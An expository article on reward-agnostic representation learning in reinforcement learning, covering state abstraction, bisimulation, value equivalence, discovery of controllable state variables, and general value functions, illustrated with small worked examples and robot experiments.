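# Reward-agnostic representation learning: agents that must serve many possible tasks

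## Rewards, values and what a representation may leave out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or game-playing program, learns by acting and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Usually a designer fixes one reward and the agent trains for it alone. In reward-agnostic representation learning, the agent first explores or studies its surroundings without a task and builds an internal description of them, called a reward-agnostic representation. It gets a reward to pursue only afterwards. Researchers hope that one such representation can serve many rewards that nobody had in mind during training.

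In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a similar position, letting them run a maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end from the first day. Others found none for ten days and improved only a little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of the rats that had eaten there all along. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout without a food reward, and he called this latent learning. Psychologists then argued for decades about what the rats had stored and whether it should be called a map.

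### States, actions and values

The mathematics starts from a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this loses no generality, since the state can always include the past. Most of the theory also makes the stronger assumption that the agent sees the full state, although a robot in a maze, for example, sees only what is in front of it.

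A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the process and the reward together make a Markov decision process. The process describes the states and transitions, which stay the same whatever the reward is, while the reward specifies the task. Some goals are hard to express as a reward of this kind. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep for its wool, where a single state or transition may not reveal whether the agent has done it. So "any task" will mean any reward function over states and actions, which covers many of the goals a person might have but not all of them.

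A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards each can expect, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value. The expected discounted sum from state s under policy π is the value V^π(s). If the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on, the sum is Q^π(s,a). Values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

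Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

The value of an action, Q^π(s,a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π might choose. The best possible policy has value functions V∗ and Q∗, where V∗(s) is the maximum of Q∗(s,a) over actions.

Murphy works through a small case. Three squares lie in a strip, numbered 1 to 3 from top to bottom, with an exit beyond each end. The agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and either exit ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from square 3, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from square 2, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from square 1. Moving up from square 2 is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, because the agent has to come back. These values depend on the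 discount factor. At γ = 0 only the move into the bottom exit has any value, and at γ = 1 the two moves from square 2 tie, because a detour doesn't reduce the return.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) distinguishes two broad ways to arrive at such numbers. A model-based agent estimates the transitions and rewards, then plans with the estimates. A model-free agent estimates Q directly. The standard model-free method, Q-learning, uses one step of experience at a time (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) and moves its current estimate of Q(s,a) slightly toward r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The transition affects the update, but the basic method keeps no separate record of it.

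Suppose the prize in the strip moves to the top exit. The model-based agent swaps in the new reward and plans again. The model-free agent has a table in which "down" is the best move everywhere, and has to unlearn it through new experience. But accurate models are hard to learn, and Abel cites results in which small one-step errors grow exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Much of the research on reward-agnostic agents looks for a middle ground, a stored quantity that remains useful when the reward changes and doesn't require the agent to simulate the future step by step. Abel also calls the boundary between the two families loose, since some algorithms effectively build a model without having a part that anyone would call one.

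### Merging states

An agent with limited memory has to ignore some details of the world. A state abstraction is a function that maps each state to an abstract state. It usually maps many states to the same abstract state, and the agent then treats them as identical. Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit across the far end. If the hallway is a grid N squares wide and M long, it has N × M states, but the agent's sideways position doesn't affect how soon it can get out. An abstraction that keeps only the distance along the hall has M states and loses nothing the agent needs for leaving.

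When is it safe to merge two states? The strictest common answer is bisimulation. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, give the definition in a form that goes back to work by Robert Givan and others. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

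- the rewards agree, R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a);
- for every group C, the chance of landing somewhere in C is the same from both, P(C|s₁,a) = P(C|s₂,a).

The second condition requires only that the two states lead to the same group with the same probability; the next states themselves may differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes what the robot's camera records but doesn't affect any reward or relevant transition, so the robot can treat the kitchen before and after as equivalent.

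An even smaller world will be useful throughout. A robot stands on the left or right side of a room, and the room has a lamp that is on or off, so there are four states. The robot can step left, step right, or press the lamp's switch, which it can reach from either side. Every action works as intended, and a step toward the side where the robot already stands leaves it in place. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each time step that it begins on the right and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. From the right, it can stay and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. From the left, it gets no reward on the first step, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The lamp affects neither value. If we group the states into "left" and "right", both conditions hold, because the states in each group give the same reward and each action takes them to the same group. The robot can therefore ignore the lamp without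 losing any reward.

The merger depends on the physics of the room as well as on the reward. If the robot stumbles in the dark, so that a step from left to right succeeds only half the time with the lamp off, the second condition fails. The best value from the dark left-hand side falls from 9 to about 8.2, and a robot that cannot tell whether the lamp is on will predict its own future wrongly. The merger also fails if any reward depends on the lamp, so an agent with many tasks may need to distinguish states that an agent with one task can merge.

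Abel describes five rules for merging states, which Lihong Li and colleagues had ordered by strictness. Looser rules merge more states. Bisimulation is the strictest. The other four require, in order, equal Q under every policy, equal Q∗ for every action, the same best action with the same value, and only the same best action. Under all but the last, the best policy in the merged world is also best in the original. The last rule can mislead an agent that plans or learns in the merged world, because states may share a best action but differ in value. All five are reward-relative abstractions, meaning that they are defined using a reward and keep the distinctions relevant to it. A different reward may need different distinctions.

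Exact rules merge nothing in worlds where no two states are quite alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied merging nearly equivalent states. The distance between two states can be measured by adding the gap in immediate reward to the discounted gap between the distributions of next states. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, does this for pairs of states and actions. Abel and colleagues show that if merged states differ by at most ε in Q∗, the lost value is at most 2ε·Rmax/(1−γ)², where Rmax is the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.2, out of a possible value of 10. The bound covers only reward, so a merger can fall well within it and still erase something that a person would consider important.

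### What makes an abstraction alien

Suppose an engineer inspects the robot's internal state to find out what it represents about the room. The engineer finds no trace of the lamp, because the lit room and the dark room produce the same code. This is a minor problem in such a small world, because the engineer soon learns to read the code as "on the left, lamp ignored". But a large learned system may have dropped thousands of distinctions, with no record of which ones.

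Groupings can also be hard to describe in ordinary words. A warehouse robot might merge states that have the same best action and the same value. A spot beside the loading dock and a spot behind the shelves then fall into one group if the best move from each is north and each is forty steps from the goal. The group is useful to the robot, but the two places look nothing alike and no ordinary word covers both. Rosas describes a case from walking that is easier to name. The function "advance the free leg" produces a right-leg command when the left leg is planted and a left-leg command when the right leg is planted. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that other groupings will have a familiar description like this one.

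An alien abstraction is a learned concept that works for the agent but matches no concept that a person has or can readily form. The term covers both missing distinctions and unfamiliar groupings, and a representation can have one without the other. For example, the robot in the room might store two yes-or-no facts: whether it is on the left, and whether the room is in one of the two conditions "left with the lamp on" or "right with the lamp off". Together, these facts identify all four states, so no information is missing, but the representation is still hard to read because a person would not think to track the second fact.

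It is an open question how alien the concepts of capable systems will be. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Hubinger's interpretation of a conjecture by Olah, a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks. Olah had compared image classifiers and found that stronger ones tended to have clearer concepts. He expected this trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which models would shift to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". That prediction was a guess about systems that did not yet exist, and neither it nor the finding concerns agents that train on many rewards.

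### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Calling an agent "ready for any reward" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

In policy evaluation for any reward, the agent can compute what a fixed policy would earn under whatever reward someone names. Murphy writes ordinary evaluation as v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where v lists the values of all states, r lists their expected immediate rewards under the policy, T is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the policy, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. If the reward depends only on the state, r enters only in the last multiplication. An agent that has stored (I − γT)⁻¹ can therefore compute the values for a new reward with one multiplication, as long as the policy stays the same.

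Finding a good policy for any reward is harder. Suppose the agent's fixed policy on the strip of three squares is "always down", and the top exit now gives a reward of 1 and the bottom exit gives 0. Evaluation correctly gives 0 from every square, because the policy never goes up. The best policy would earn 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from squares 1, 2 and 3. The agent can improve by picking, in each square, the action that looks best if it follows the old policy afterwards. This changes only its move in square 1, because if it moved up from square 2, the old policy would take it back down. The agent needs two more rounds of evaluation and improvement to correct its moves in square 2 and then square 3. An agent that prepared for a single policy has no stored answers for these later rounds.

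Both abilities above assume that the agent has learned how its world behaves, which depends on the data it has. A recording of an agent that only ever walked down, for example, contains nothing about the top exit. Gathering enough experience for any later reward is a separate task. It resembles what Murphy calls pure exploration, in which the agent interacts with the world to learn how it works and computes a policy only at the end. Exploring well does not by itself give the agent a policy, because it still has to plan. An agent may also be able to produce good policies on demand without ever having explored, if people gave it a suitable dataset.

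Two claims about agents with such abilities are in dispute. The first is that an agent able to serve arbitrary tasks must have a world model, meaning an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, either stored explicitly or recoverable from its behavior. The second is that generality makes an agent's concepts less alien. People pursue many goals in the same world, so an agent that must do the same might draw the same distinctions they do. The room example gives some support to both claims, but also a reason for caution about the second. A robot that must be ready for tasks involving the lamp can no longer ignore it, but it could still store the lamp in the roundabout form described above.

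## What must be kept when one task becomes many

The robot could ignore the lamp in its room because it was rewarded only for standing on the right. Each new task can reduce what an agent can ignore. How much it can still ignore depends on which tasks it may meet, and if these include every possible reward function, it can ignore almost nothing.

### A reward for each state

An abstraction that preserves optimal values for every reward must keep all the states of a finite world apart. If the reward is 1 in some state s and 0 in every other state, bisimulation forbids merging s with any other state t because their immediate rewards differ. The looser rules that compare optimal values also forbid it. The agent gets no reward in t, so V∗(t) is at most γ times the highest value in the world. Since γ is below 1, t cannot have the highest value. This is true of every state other than s, so s must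 have the highest value, and V∗(s) is larger than V∗(t). The same argument works for every choice of s.

Dropping the reward condition from bisimulation doesn't help, because the remaining condition requires only that merged states lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. A single group containing every state passes this test, since every action leads back into the group with probability 1. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) describe the same failure in neural networks in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A network that learns only to predict its own next abstract state can map every input to zero and always be right. They instead train the network, without using reward, to identify which action connected two consecutive states and to distinguish real pairs of consecutive states from fake ones.

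The loosest merging rule requires only that two states share a best action. It is harder to find a reward that breaks this rule, especially when the two states have identical transitions. Suppose a delivery robot starts at either a north dock or a south dock, and from each dock one action takes it to the office and another to the garage, where the episode ends. The reward depends only on the state and is 5 at the north dock, 0 at the south dock, 1 at the office and 0 at the garage. With γ = 0.9, going to the office is worth 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 from the north dock, and going to the garage is worth 5. From the south dock, the two actions are worth 0.9 and 0. The gap is 0.9 in both cases because the robot receives the dock's reward whichever action it takes. So under any reward that depends only on the state, the two docks can share an optimal action, and a policy can treat them as one state even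 when their values differ.

Rewards on state-action pairs close this loophole. Suppose the robot gets 1 for going to the office from the north dock, 1 for going to the garage from the south dock, and 0 for everything else. A robot that cannot tell the docks apart will choose wrongly at one of them. The same construction works for any two states in any world with at least two actions. Every action in the other states earns 1, while in each of the two chosen states only one action earns 1, a different one in each. An agent can earn the maximum of 1 at every step only if it picks the right action whenever it is in either state. Even the loosest rule therefore cannot merge any two states if it must cover all rewards on state-action pairs.

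*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a representation as sufficient for a set of reward functions if any two states with the same representation have the same optimal policy under every reward in the set. A stricter version requires the same Q∗. The paper proves that one training objective yields a sufficient representation for all rewards that depend only on the state. This objective maximizes the information that the current representation and action together carry about the next representation. The paper adds that the representation may still drop random noise that is drawn afresh at each step. The docks show how these two claims can both hold, because states that differ only in such noise have identical transitions and so share a best action, even though a reward that depended on the noise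 would give them different values.

### Value equivalence

An agent can also keep every state distinct and simplify its model of how they connect. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the question of how wrong such a model can be before planning suffers.

An agent that plans with values repeatedly applies the Bellman update. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update computes for every state the expected reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. The result is written T_π v. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and v in 𝒱.

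A false model of the room might have the lamp go on or off at random at every step. For the task of standing on the right, the value function is 10 on the right and 9 on the left, whatever the lamp does, so the false model and the true one give identical updates. A second task gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the lamp on. Its optimal values are 10 with the lamp on and 9 with it off, since a single press turns it on. For a robot that leaves the switch alone in a lit room, the true model gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the false model gives 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.55, so the updates no longer match.

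The general property is that enlarging Π or 𝒱 can remove models from the equivalent set but can never add any. Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set shrinks. Suppose that the agent knows the rewards, and that there are m policies and k functions, none of them redundant. The set of transition models equivalent to the true one then has dimension at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The dimension counts how many numbers in the model remain free.

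With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition table has 200 entries, of which 180 are free because each row must sum to 1. If one policy always chooses the first action and another always chooses the second, then m = 2 and the bound is 10 × (20 − 10) = 100 at k = 5. At k = 10 the bound is 0, and only the true model is left. (The bound doesn't use the fact that rows sum to 1. With that fact, nine independent functions are enough if no weighted sum of them is a nonzero constant.) With only one policy, the bound is still 100 at k = 10, because no amount of information about that policy's results determines what the other action would have done.

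The functions in 𝒱 can be the value functions of tasks. Under a fixed policy, a task with reward r has the value function v = (I − γT)⁻¹r. If ten tasks each give a reward of 1 in a different state and 0 elsewhere, their value functions are the ten columns of (I − γT)⁻¹, which are linearly independent because the matrix is invertible. Ten simple tasks are therefore enough to reach k = 10, and a model that gives correct updates on all ten functions for both policies must have every transition probability right. An eleventh task requires nothing more of the model, because its value function under the same policy is a weighted sum of the ten. Successor features use this fact.

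This standard is demanding because it can require correct updates on functions that are not the value of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relaxed it in *Proper Value Equivalence*. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it assigns each of those policies its true value function. For example, a robot might have two levers, one that drops it into pit A and one that drops it into pit B, and it can never leave either pit or get any reward there. Both pits are worth 0 under every policy, so a model that swaps them still gets every value right. This model would fail the original definition, applied to all functions, because some function assigns 1 to pit A and 0 to pit B. But the mistake is harmless for this task. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all policies, any optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the real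 world.

They also show that background variables can behave arbitrarily in such a model, as long as they don't affect the value of any policy in the set. In the lamp room, the value of a policy such as "step right only when the lamp is on" depends on the lamp, even if the reward doesn't. A model that predicts the lamp wrongly can work for policies that ignore the lamp but fail once the set includes this one.

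The model has this remaining freedom only because the reward is fixed. If someone later offers a reward in pit A, the robot with the swapped model pulls the wrong lever. If the reward can be anything, the freedom disappears, because two models that give a policy the same values (I − γT)⁻¹r for every r must have the same inverse matrix, and hence the same T. Matching values for a set of policies that together try every action in every state therefore determines the whole transition table. So when the tasks include every reward, only the true model satisfies either definition. Both definitions apply to agents that plan with a model. A theorem on general agents, discussed later, addresses whether an agent that never plans must also contain this information.

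### Rewards for things the agent can change

Few designers want an agent that can serve every possible reward, so in practice the question is which families of rewards let the agent discard useful amounts of information. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) shows that, when the state consists of separate variables, an agent serving one reward can keep only the variables the reward depends on and those that influence them, directly or indirectly. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The agent also needs the two velocities, because they determine the next position and angle. For a family of rewards, the agent can keep every variable that appears on the list for at least one of them. This reduces what it must represent substantially if the combined list leaves out much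 of the state.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) is designed for rewards that concern things the agent can influence. In its example, a robot faces two doors and a clock. The doors are controllable variables because the robot's actions affect them. An obstacle that might block a door is "action-relevant" because the robot can't move it, but it changes what the robot's actions do. The clock has no effect on the doors or the obstacle, so Causal Dynamics Learning drops the clock and keeps the rest. A bisimulation built for opening door A would have dropped door B as well, making it useless for the task of opening door B.

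The method finds these influences without a reward. For each pair of variables, it predicts the second variable's next value twice, once from the action and the whole current state and once with the first variable left out. If leaving it out makes the prediction noticeably worse, the method records an influence. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models in a simulated chemistry environment and a simulated tabletop where a robot moves objects. The models were about as accurate in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, while models that used every variable to predict every other lost 60 to 90 percent of their accuracy in some of the complex environments. Leaving out unneeded variables therefore saves memory and also makes predictions more reliable in unfamiliar states, since an unfamiliar time on the clock can't affect a prediction about a door if that prediction doesn't use the clock.

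A television now replaces the lamp in the robot's room. It shows channel 7 or channel 4 and has a 10 percent chance of switching at each step. The robot cannot affect it, and it doesn't affect the robot's movements, so Causal Dynamics Learning discards it. This loses nothing needed for the old task of standing on the right.

Suppose the reward is instead 1 for each step that begins with the robot on the right while channel 7 is showing. Under the best policy, standing on the right is worth about 6.8 when channel 7 is on and about 3.2 when channel 4 is on. A robot without the television in its representation cannot tell these situations apart, so it will predict its future reward wrongly. It can still act optimally by going to the right and waiting there. It can no longer do so if a charger on the left also gives 0.5 per step, because the best policy is then to go right when channel 7 is showing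 and left when channel 4 is. That policy earns 0.7 per step in the long run, while a policy that depends only on the robot's side of the room earns 0.5.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such losses cannot occur when the reward is a sum of two parts, one of which depends only on uncontrollable variables. The total value then splits into two corresponding sums. The uncontrollable sum is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can optimize the other alone. A reward of 1 whenever channel 7 is on, wherever the robot stands, has this form. The charger task does not, because the channel determines the value of standing on the right.

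An agent can drop an uncontrollable variable altogether only if the variable also has no influence on the controllable ones. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that removes uncontrollable information under these two conditions, and gives an example of how each can fail. A sailor cannot ignore the wind because it changes the effect of steering, and a driver cannot ignore a traffic light because it changes the reward for driving on.

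Causal Dynamics Learning gives a counterexample to its own approach, a reward for opening door A when the clock shows 1 pm, and accepts that an agent for all tasks could omit no variable. It assumes that such rewards are relatively uncommon in practice. This looks optimistic for a robot that takes instructions from people, who often ask for things that depend on the time, the weather or what somebody else is doing, none of which the agent controls.

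An agent could keep the television in its state and still benefit from knowing that no action affects it. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) describes learning algorithms for worlds whose variables are already divided into controllable and uncontrollable ones. The algorithms keep both kinds in the state and use the division to learn faster. For example, the television's channel changes with the same probability whatever the robot does, so one observation of a change gives information about every action.

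### Finding the controllable part in camera images

Causal Dynamics Learning starts with a list of variables, but a robot with a camera has only pixels and has to discover what in them it can control. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, AC-State, in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. They assume that the images reflect two hidden parts. One changes deterministically with the agent's actions, and the other changes by itself and never interacts with the first.

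AC-State takes two images some number of steps apart, encodes each as one of a limited set of codes, and trains a network to predict from the codes the first action the agent took between them. The robot's position helps with this prediction, but the television doesn't, as long as the robot's actions didn't depend on it while gathering the data. Training also favors using as few codes as possible, so the codes leave out the television. The AC-State paper contrasts this with methods that learn to reconstruct the image, which on a divided freeway would use capacity to represent every car on the far side of the barrier. AC-State recovered nearly exact controllable states for a robot arm amid changing lights and backgrounds, and for an agent in a maze shared with other agents. It used no rewards, and many of the experiments needed only a few thousand interactions.

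The guarantee in the title turned out to be too strong. The original proof assumed that comparing images up to D steps apart was enough, where D is the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) refutes this with a four-state world where D = 3. In that world, the agent's choice in one state can determine which of two others it occupies four steps later, but never sooner. Comparisons over three steps or fewer give the network no reason to distinguish those two states, so it merges them. The comparisons may have to span as many as 2D² + D steps, or 21 in this case, and in worlds that move in fixed cycles, no number of steps is enough. Levine and colleagues restored the guarantee by adding a small forward model, so that the network learns to predict the next code from the current code and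 the action, as well as predicting actions.

Even the corrected proof covers only a finite set of controllable states with deterministic transitions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) applies a related method to continuous movement and notes that the original theory excludes such problems.

A deeper limitation is that methods of this kind deliberately discard what the agent cannot control, such as the television. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) states that the uncontrollable factor is irrelevant for control and so need not be learned. This assumes that no future reward will depend on that factor. Rakelly and colleagues had already shown that objectives based on predicting actions are insufficient for some rewards. For example, a self-driving car cannot drive safely if its representation leaves out the color of the traffic light ahead. They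 also prove that requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't fix the problem in general, because two states may give the same reward now and lead to different rewards later.

Two systems from October 2026 treat uncontrollable information differently. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns from video without rewards, splits its internal state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and uses only the controllable part to choose actions. According to the paper, ignoring the uncontrollable part works for things like background clutter but fails when something uncontrollable interferes with the task directly, for example by blocking the view. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts information into four groups by whether it is controllable and whether it helps to predict reward, and keeps all four.

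This sorting improved planning modestly. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the model's score rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions. In four new environments, neither the original model nor the sorted one did meaningfully better than chance. The labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" also come from the rewards in the training data, so a new task can make them wrong. The model still has the information, so it can be relabeled, whereas an agent that has deleted the television has to learn about it from scratch.

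### Tasks drawn from a distribution

A designer can specify a probability distribution over tasks instead of a set of permitted rewards. Abel studies an agent that receives tasks drawn one after another from a fixed but unknown distribution. The agent merges two states if they pass a similarity test in all but a small fraction of tasks, roughly δ. With high probability over the tasks, the resulting abstraction can still represent a good policy. The agent can estimate this abstraction after solving a finite sample of tasks.

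Abel cuts the range of Q∗ values into intervals of equal width, and counts two states as similar if their values fall into the same interval for every action. This divides the states cleanly into groups. Merging states whose Q∗ values differ by at most some threshold, say 1, may not. A state with value 0 matches one with value 0.9, which matches one with value 1.8, but the first and third don't match each other. Finding the smallest valid grouping under such a rule can be computationally intractable.

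The survey *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the guarantee holds only in tabular settings, where the world is small enough for the agent to list every state, which limits its use in large systems. Abel also proves that some algorithms that explore efficiently in the full world are not guaranteed to do so in the merged one, so the agent may not find a good policy quickly even if one exists there.

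Another problem is that the definition accounts only for how often a distinction matters. A designer who cares about how much it matters would have to add that separately. Suppose that δ is 0.05 and that a fire alarm matters in one task out of a hundred. The agent may then merge states that differ only in whether the alarm is ringing, because they are equivalent in 99 percent of tasks.

### Dependence on the state description

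Task independence is therefore always relative to a family of rewards, such as every reward on states, every reward on controllable variables, or most of the rewards in some distribution. It is also relative to the designer's initial description of the state, because the argument from single-state rewards separates only the states that the description distinguishes. If the television is outside the robot camera's view, nothing built from the current image will serve the channel 7 task. A richer description can also separate states that used to be interchangeable. If the delivery robot's state on reaching the office recorded which dock it had come from, the two docks would no longer have identical transitions, and the best action could differ between them even for a reward on states alone.

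Whether a variable is controllable also depends on how the states are described. The room with the television has four states, which a designer would naturally record as the robot's side and the channel. Suppose the software instead stores the robot's side and a variable called "matched", which is true if the robot is on the right with channel 7 showing or on the left with channel 4 showing. These two variables identify the same four states, but a step across the room now changes both. By the rule of Causal Dynamics Learning, both are therefore controllable, so the agent no longer discards the channel.

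## General value functions and universal value function approximators

An agent whose later tasks may involve the lamp or the television has to keep them in its state and learn something about them before it knows the reward. An ordinary value function doesn't help, because it predicts only reward. Researchers have extended it in two ways. A general value function (GVF) predicts the future total of any signal the agent can measure, such as brightness or power use. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single network that takes a state and a goal and outputs the value for that goal.

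### From a plain question to a GVF

A GVF has three parts:

- a policy π, which is the behavior the prediction is about;
- a cumulant c, which is the signal to add up in place of reward;
- a continuation function γ(s), a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the fixed discount factor and can differ from state to state.

Together they fix a value for every state through a Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) [c(s,a,s′) + γ(s′) V(s′)], with the sum running over actions a and next states s′.

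If the cumulant is the reward and γ(s) is constant, the general value function is the ordinary value function V^π. If the continuation γ(s) is 0 in some state, the predicted sum ends when the agent reaches that state, but the agent carries on. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a runner's spouse who cares about when the runner gets home for dinner, regardless of when the race ends.

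They also turned the question "How long until I touch a wall if I drive straight?" into a GVF for a real robot. The policy always drives forward. The cumulant is 1 on every step, so the sum counts steps. The continuation is 0 once the front distance sensor passes a threshold that indicates a nearby wall, and 1 otherwise. If the robot is four steps from that point, the value is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, or about 0.12 seconds at 30 milliseconds per step. Now suppose the wheels slip half the time, and each slip leaves the robot in place. The value from one step away satisfies V = 1 + 0.5V, so V = 2, and the value from four steps away is 8. The prediction is an average over possible outcomes, and it is finite only if the robot eventually reaches a wall.

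Changing one part of a GVF changes what it predicts. With electrical power as the cumulant, the same GVF predicts the energy the robot will use before it reaches the wall. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses GVFs to predict how long machines will keep working and how they will fail.

### Thousands of predictions on one robot

Horde is an architecture in which many small learners, called demons, run in parallel, each learning one GVF. All demons receive the same features, a long list of numbers computed from a robot's sensors, and each predicts using its own weighted sum of them. Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the condition of its motors. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. When the researchers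 moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, then to a wooden floor, the prediction adjusted each time.

*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) increased the number of predictions. "Nexting" is a term from psychology for the small predictions that people and animals constantly make about what they will sense next, such as the next note of a melody. The Critterbot learned 2,160 predictions while following the walls of a two-meter pen for over three hours. They covered 53 sensor readings and 487 internal features, each at four timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. The discount factor sets the timescale. At ten steps per second, for example, γ = 0.9875 corresponds to 1/(1 − 0.9875) = 80 steps, or 8 seconds. A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds available at each step. Most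 of the learning took place in the first 30 minutes.

A lamp stood at one edge of the pen. After two and a half hours, the robot's prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it moved away. No reward depended on the lamp. The predictions relied on the robot's routine, so they became less accurate for a while when it stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors.

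### Learning about one policy while following another

All 2,160 predictions were about the wall-following policy the robot was using. But an agent preparing for unknown tasks needs to know what would happen if it behaved in other ways, and it can follow only one policy at a time. In off-policy learning, the agent learns about one policy, called the target policy, from experience it gathered with another, called the behavior policy.

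Suppose the robot in the lamp room picks among its three actions at random, and the target policy is "always step right". The robot will step right ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. The Bellman equation lets a learner use a single step to the right instead of a long run, because its current prediction supplies the value of everything afterwards. To correct for the difference in behavior, the learner weights each step by the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy, which is 3 for a step right and 0 for anything else. One stream of experience can therefore train any number of GVFs, provided that the behavior policy sometimes takes the actions their target policies would take.

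Sutton and colleagues had the Critterbot spin left and right at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned a policy for maximizing a different sensor reading. All eight policies ended up close to optimal. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight of them in turn would have taken twice as long, and the saving grows with the number of demons. In another test, the robot wandered at random for eight and a half hours. A demon trained on that record was then given control, and it typically turned the robot toward a bright light and drove straight to it.

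White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, used a robot's mostly random behavior to train 795 predictions about five simple policies, such as "keep reversing". They checked the predictions by interrupting that behavior and running each policy for five seconds. They then trained predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies at once, with each update taking 85 milliseconds. These were too many policies to test by running them, so they evaluated the predictions indirectly, using an error estimate computed during learning that had followed the real error in the smaller experiment.

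Standard off-policy methods such as Q-learning may also become unstable when combined with function approximation. White and colleagues used an algorithm with a convergence guarantee, but some early runs still diverged when they chose poor learning rates.

### Knowledge as prediction

Sutton and colleagues proposed that value functions could express all knowledge of the world, since each has a precise meaning that the agent can check against its own experience. Ring (2021) argues for this at length in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*. On this view, knowing that my keys are in my pocket means predicting that I will feel them if I put my hand there. Ring contrasts this with CYC, a huge hand-built database of facts whose operators asked website visitors to confirm statements such as "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows". A person can judge that by imagining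 lifting both, but the database had no experience of lifting anything.

GVFs can be layered, with the output of one serving as the cumulant of the next. A robot might learn to predict whether it would touch something if it reached forward. It could then use that prediction as the cumulant for learning to predict whether there would be something to touch if it turned left first. Ring describes twelve such layers, from pixels and touch sensors up to walls, rooms and floor plans. This was a thought experiment, so it shows that GVFs can express these concepts but not that an agent would find them by itself.

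The main difficulty is that someone has to choose the predictions, and even a fixed set of sensors can be combined with endless policies and timescales. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, point out that in practical systems for artificial limbs and laser welding, engineers specified by hand both what to predict and how to use the result. The choice limits what the agent can do later, since thousands of GVFs about wheel speed are no use for a task about the lamp. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish a predictive model, which can be used to answer almost any query about the future given enough computing time, from stored predictions, which give quick answers to particular queries. One systematic choice is a GVF for each state, with visits to that state as the cumulant, which gives the successor representation.

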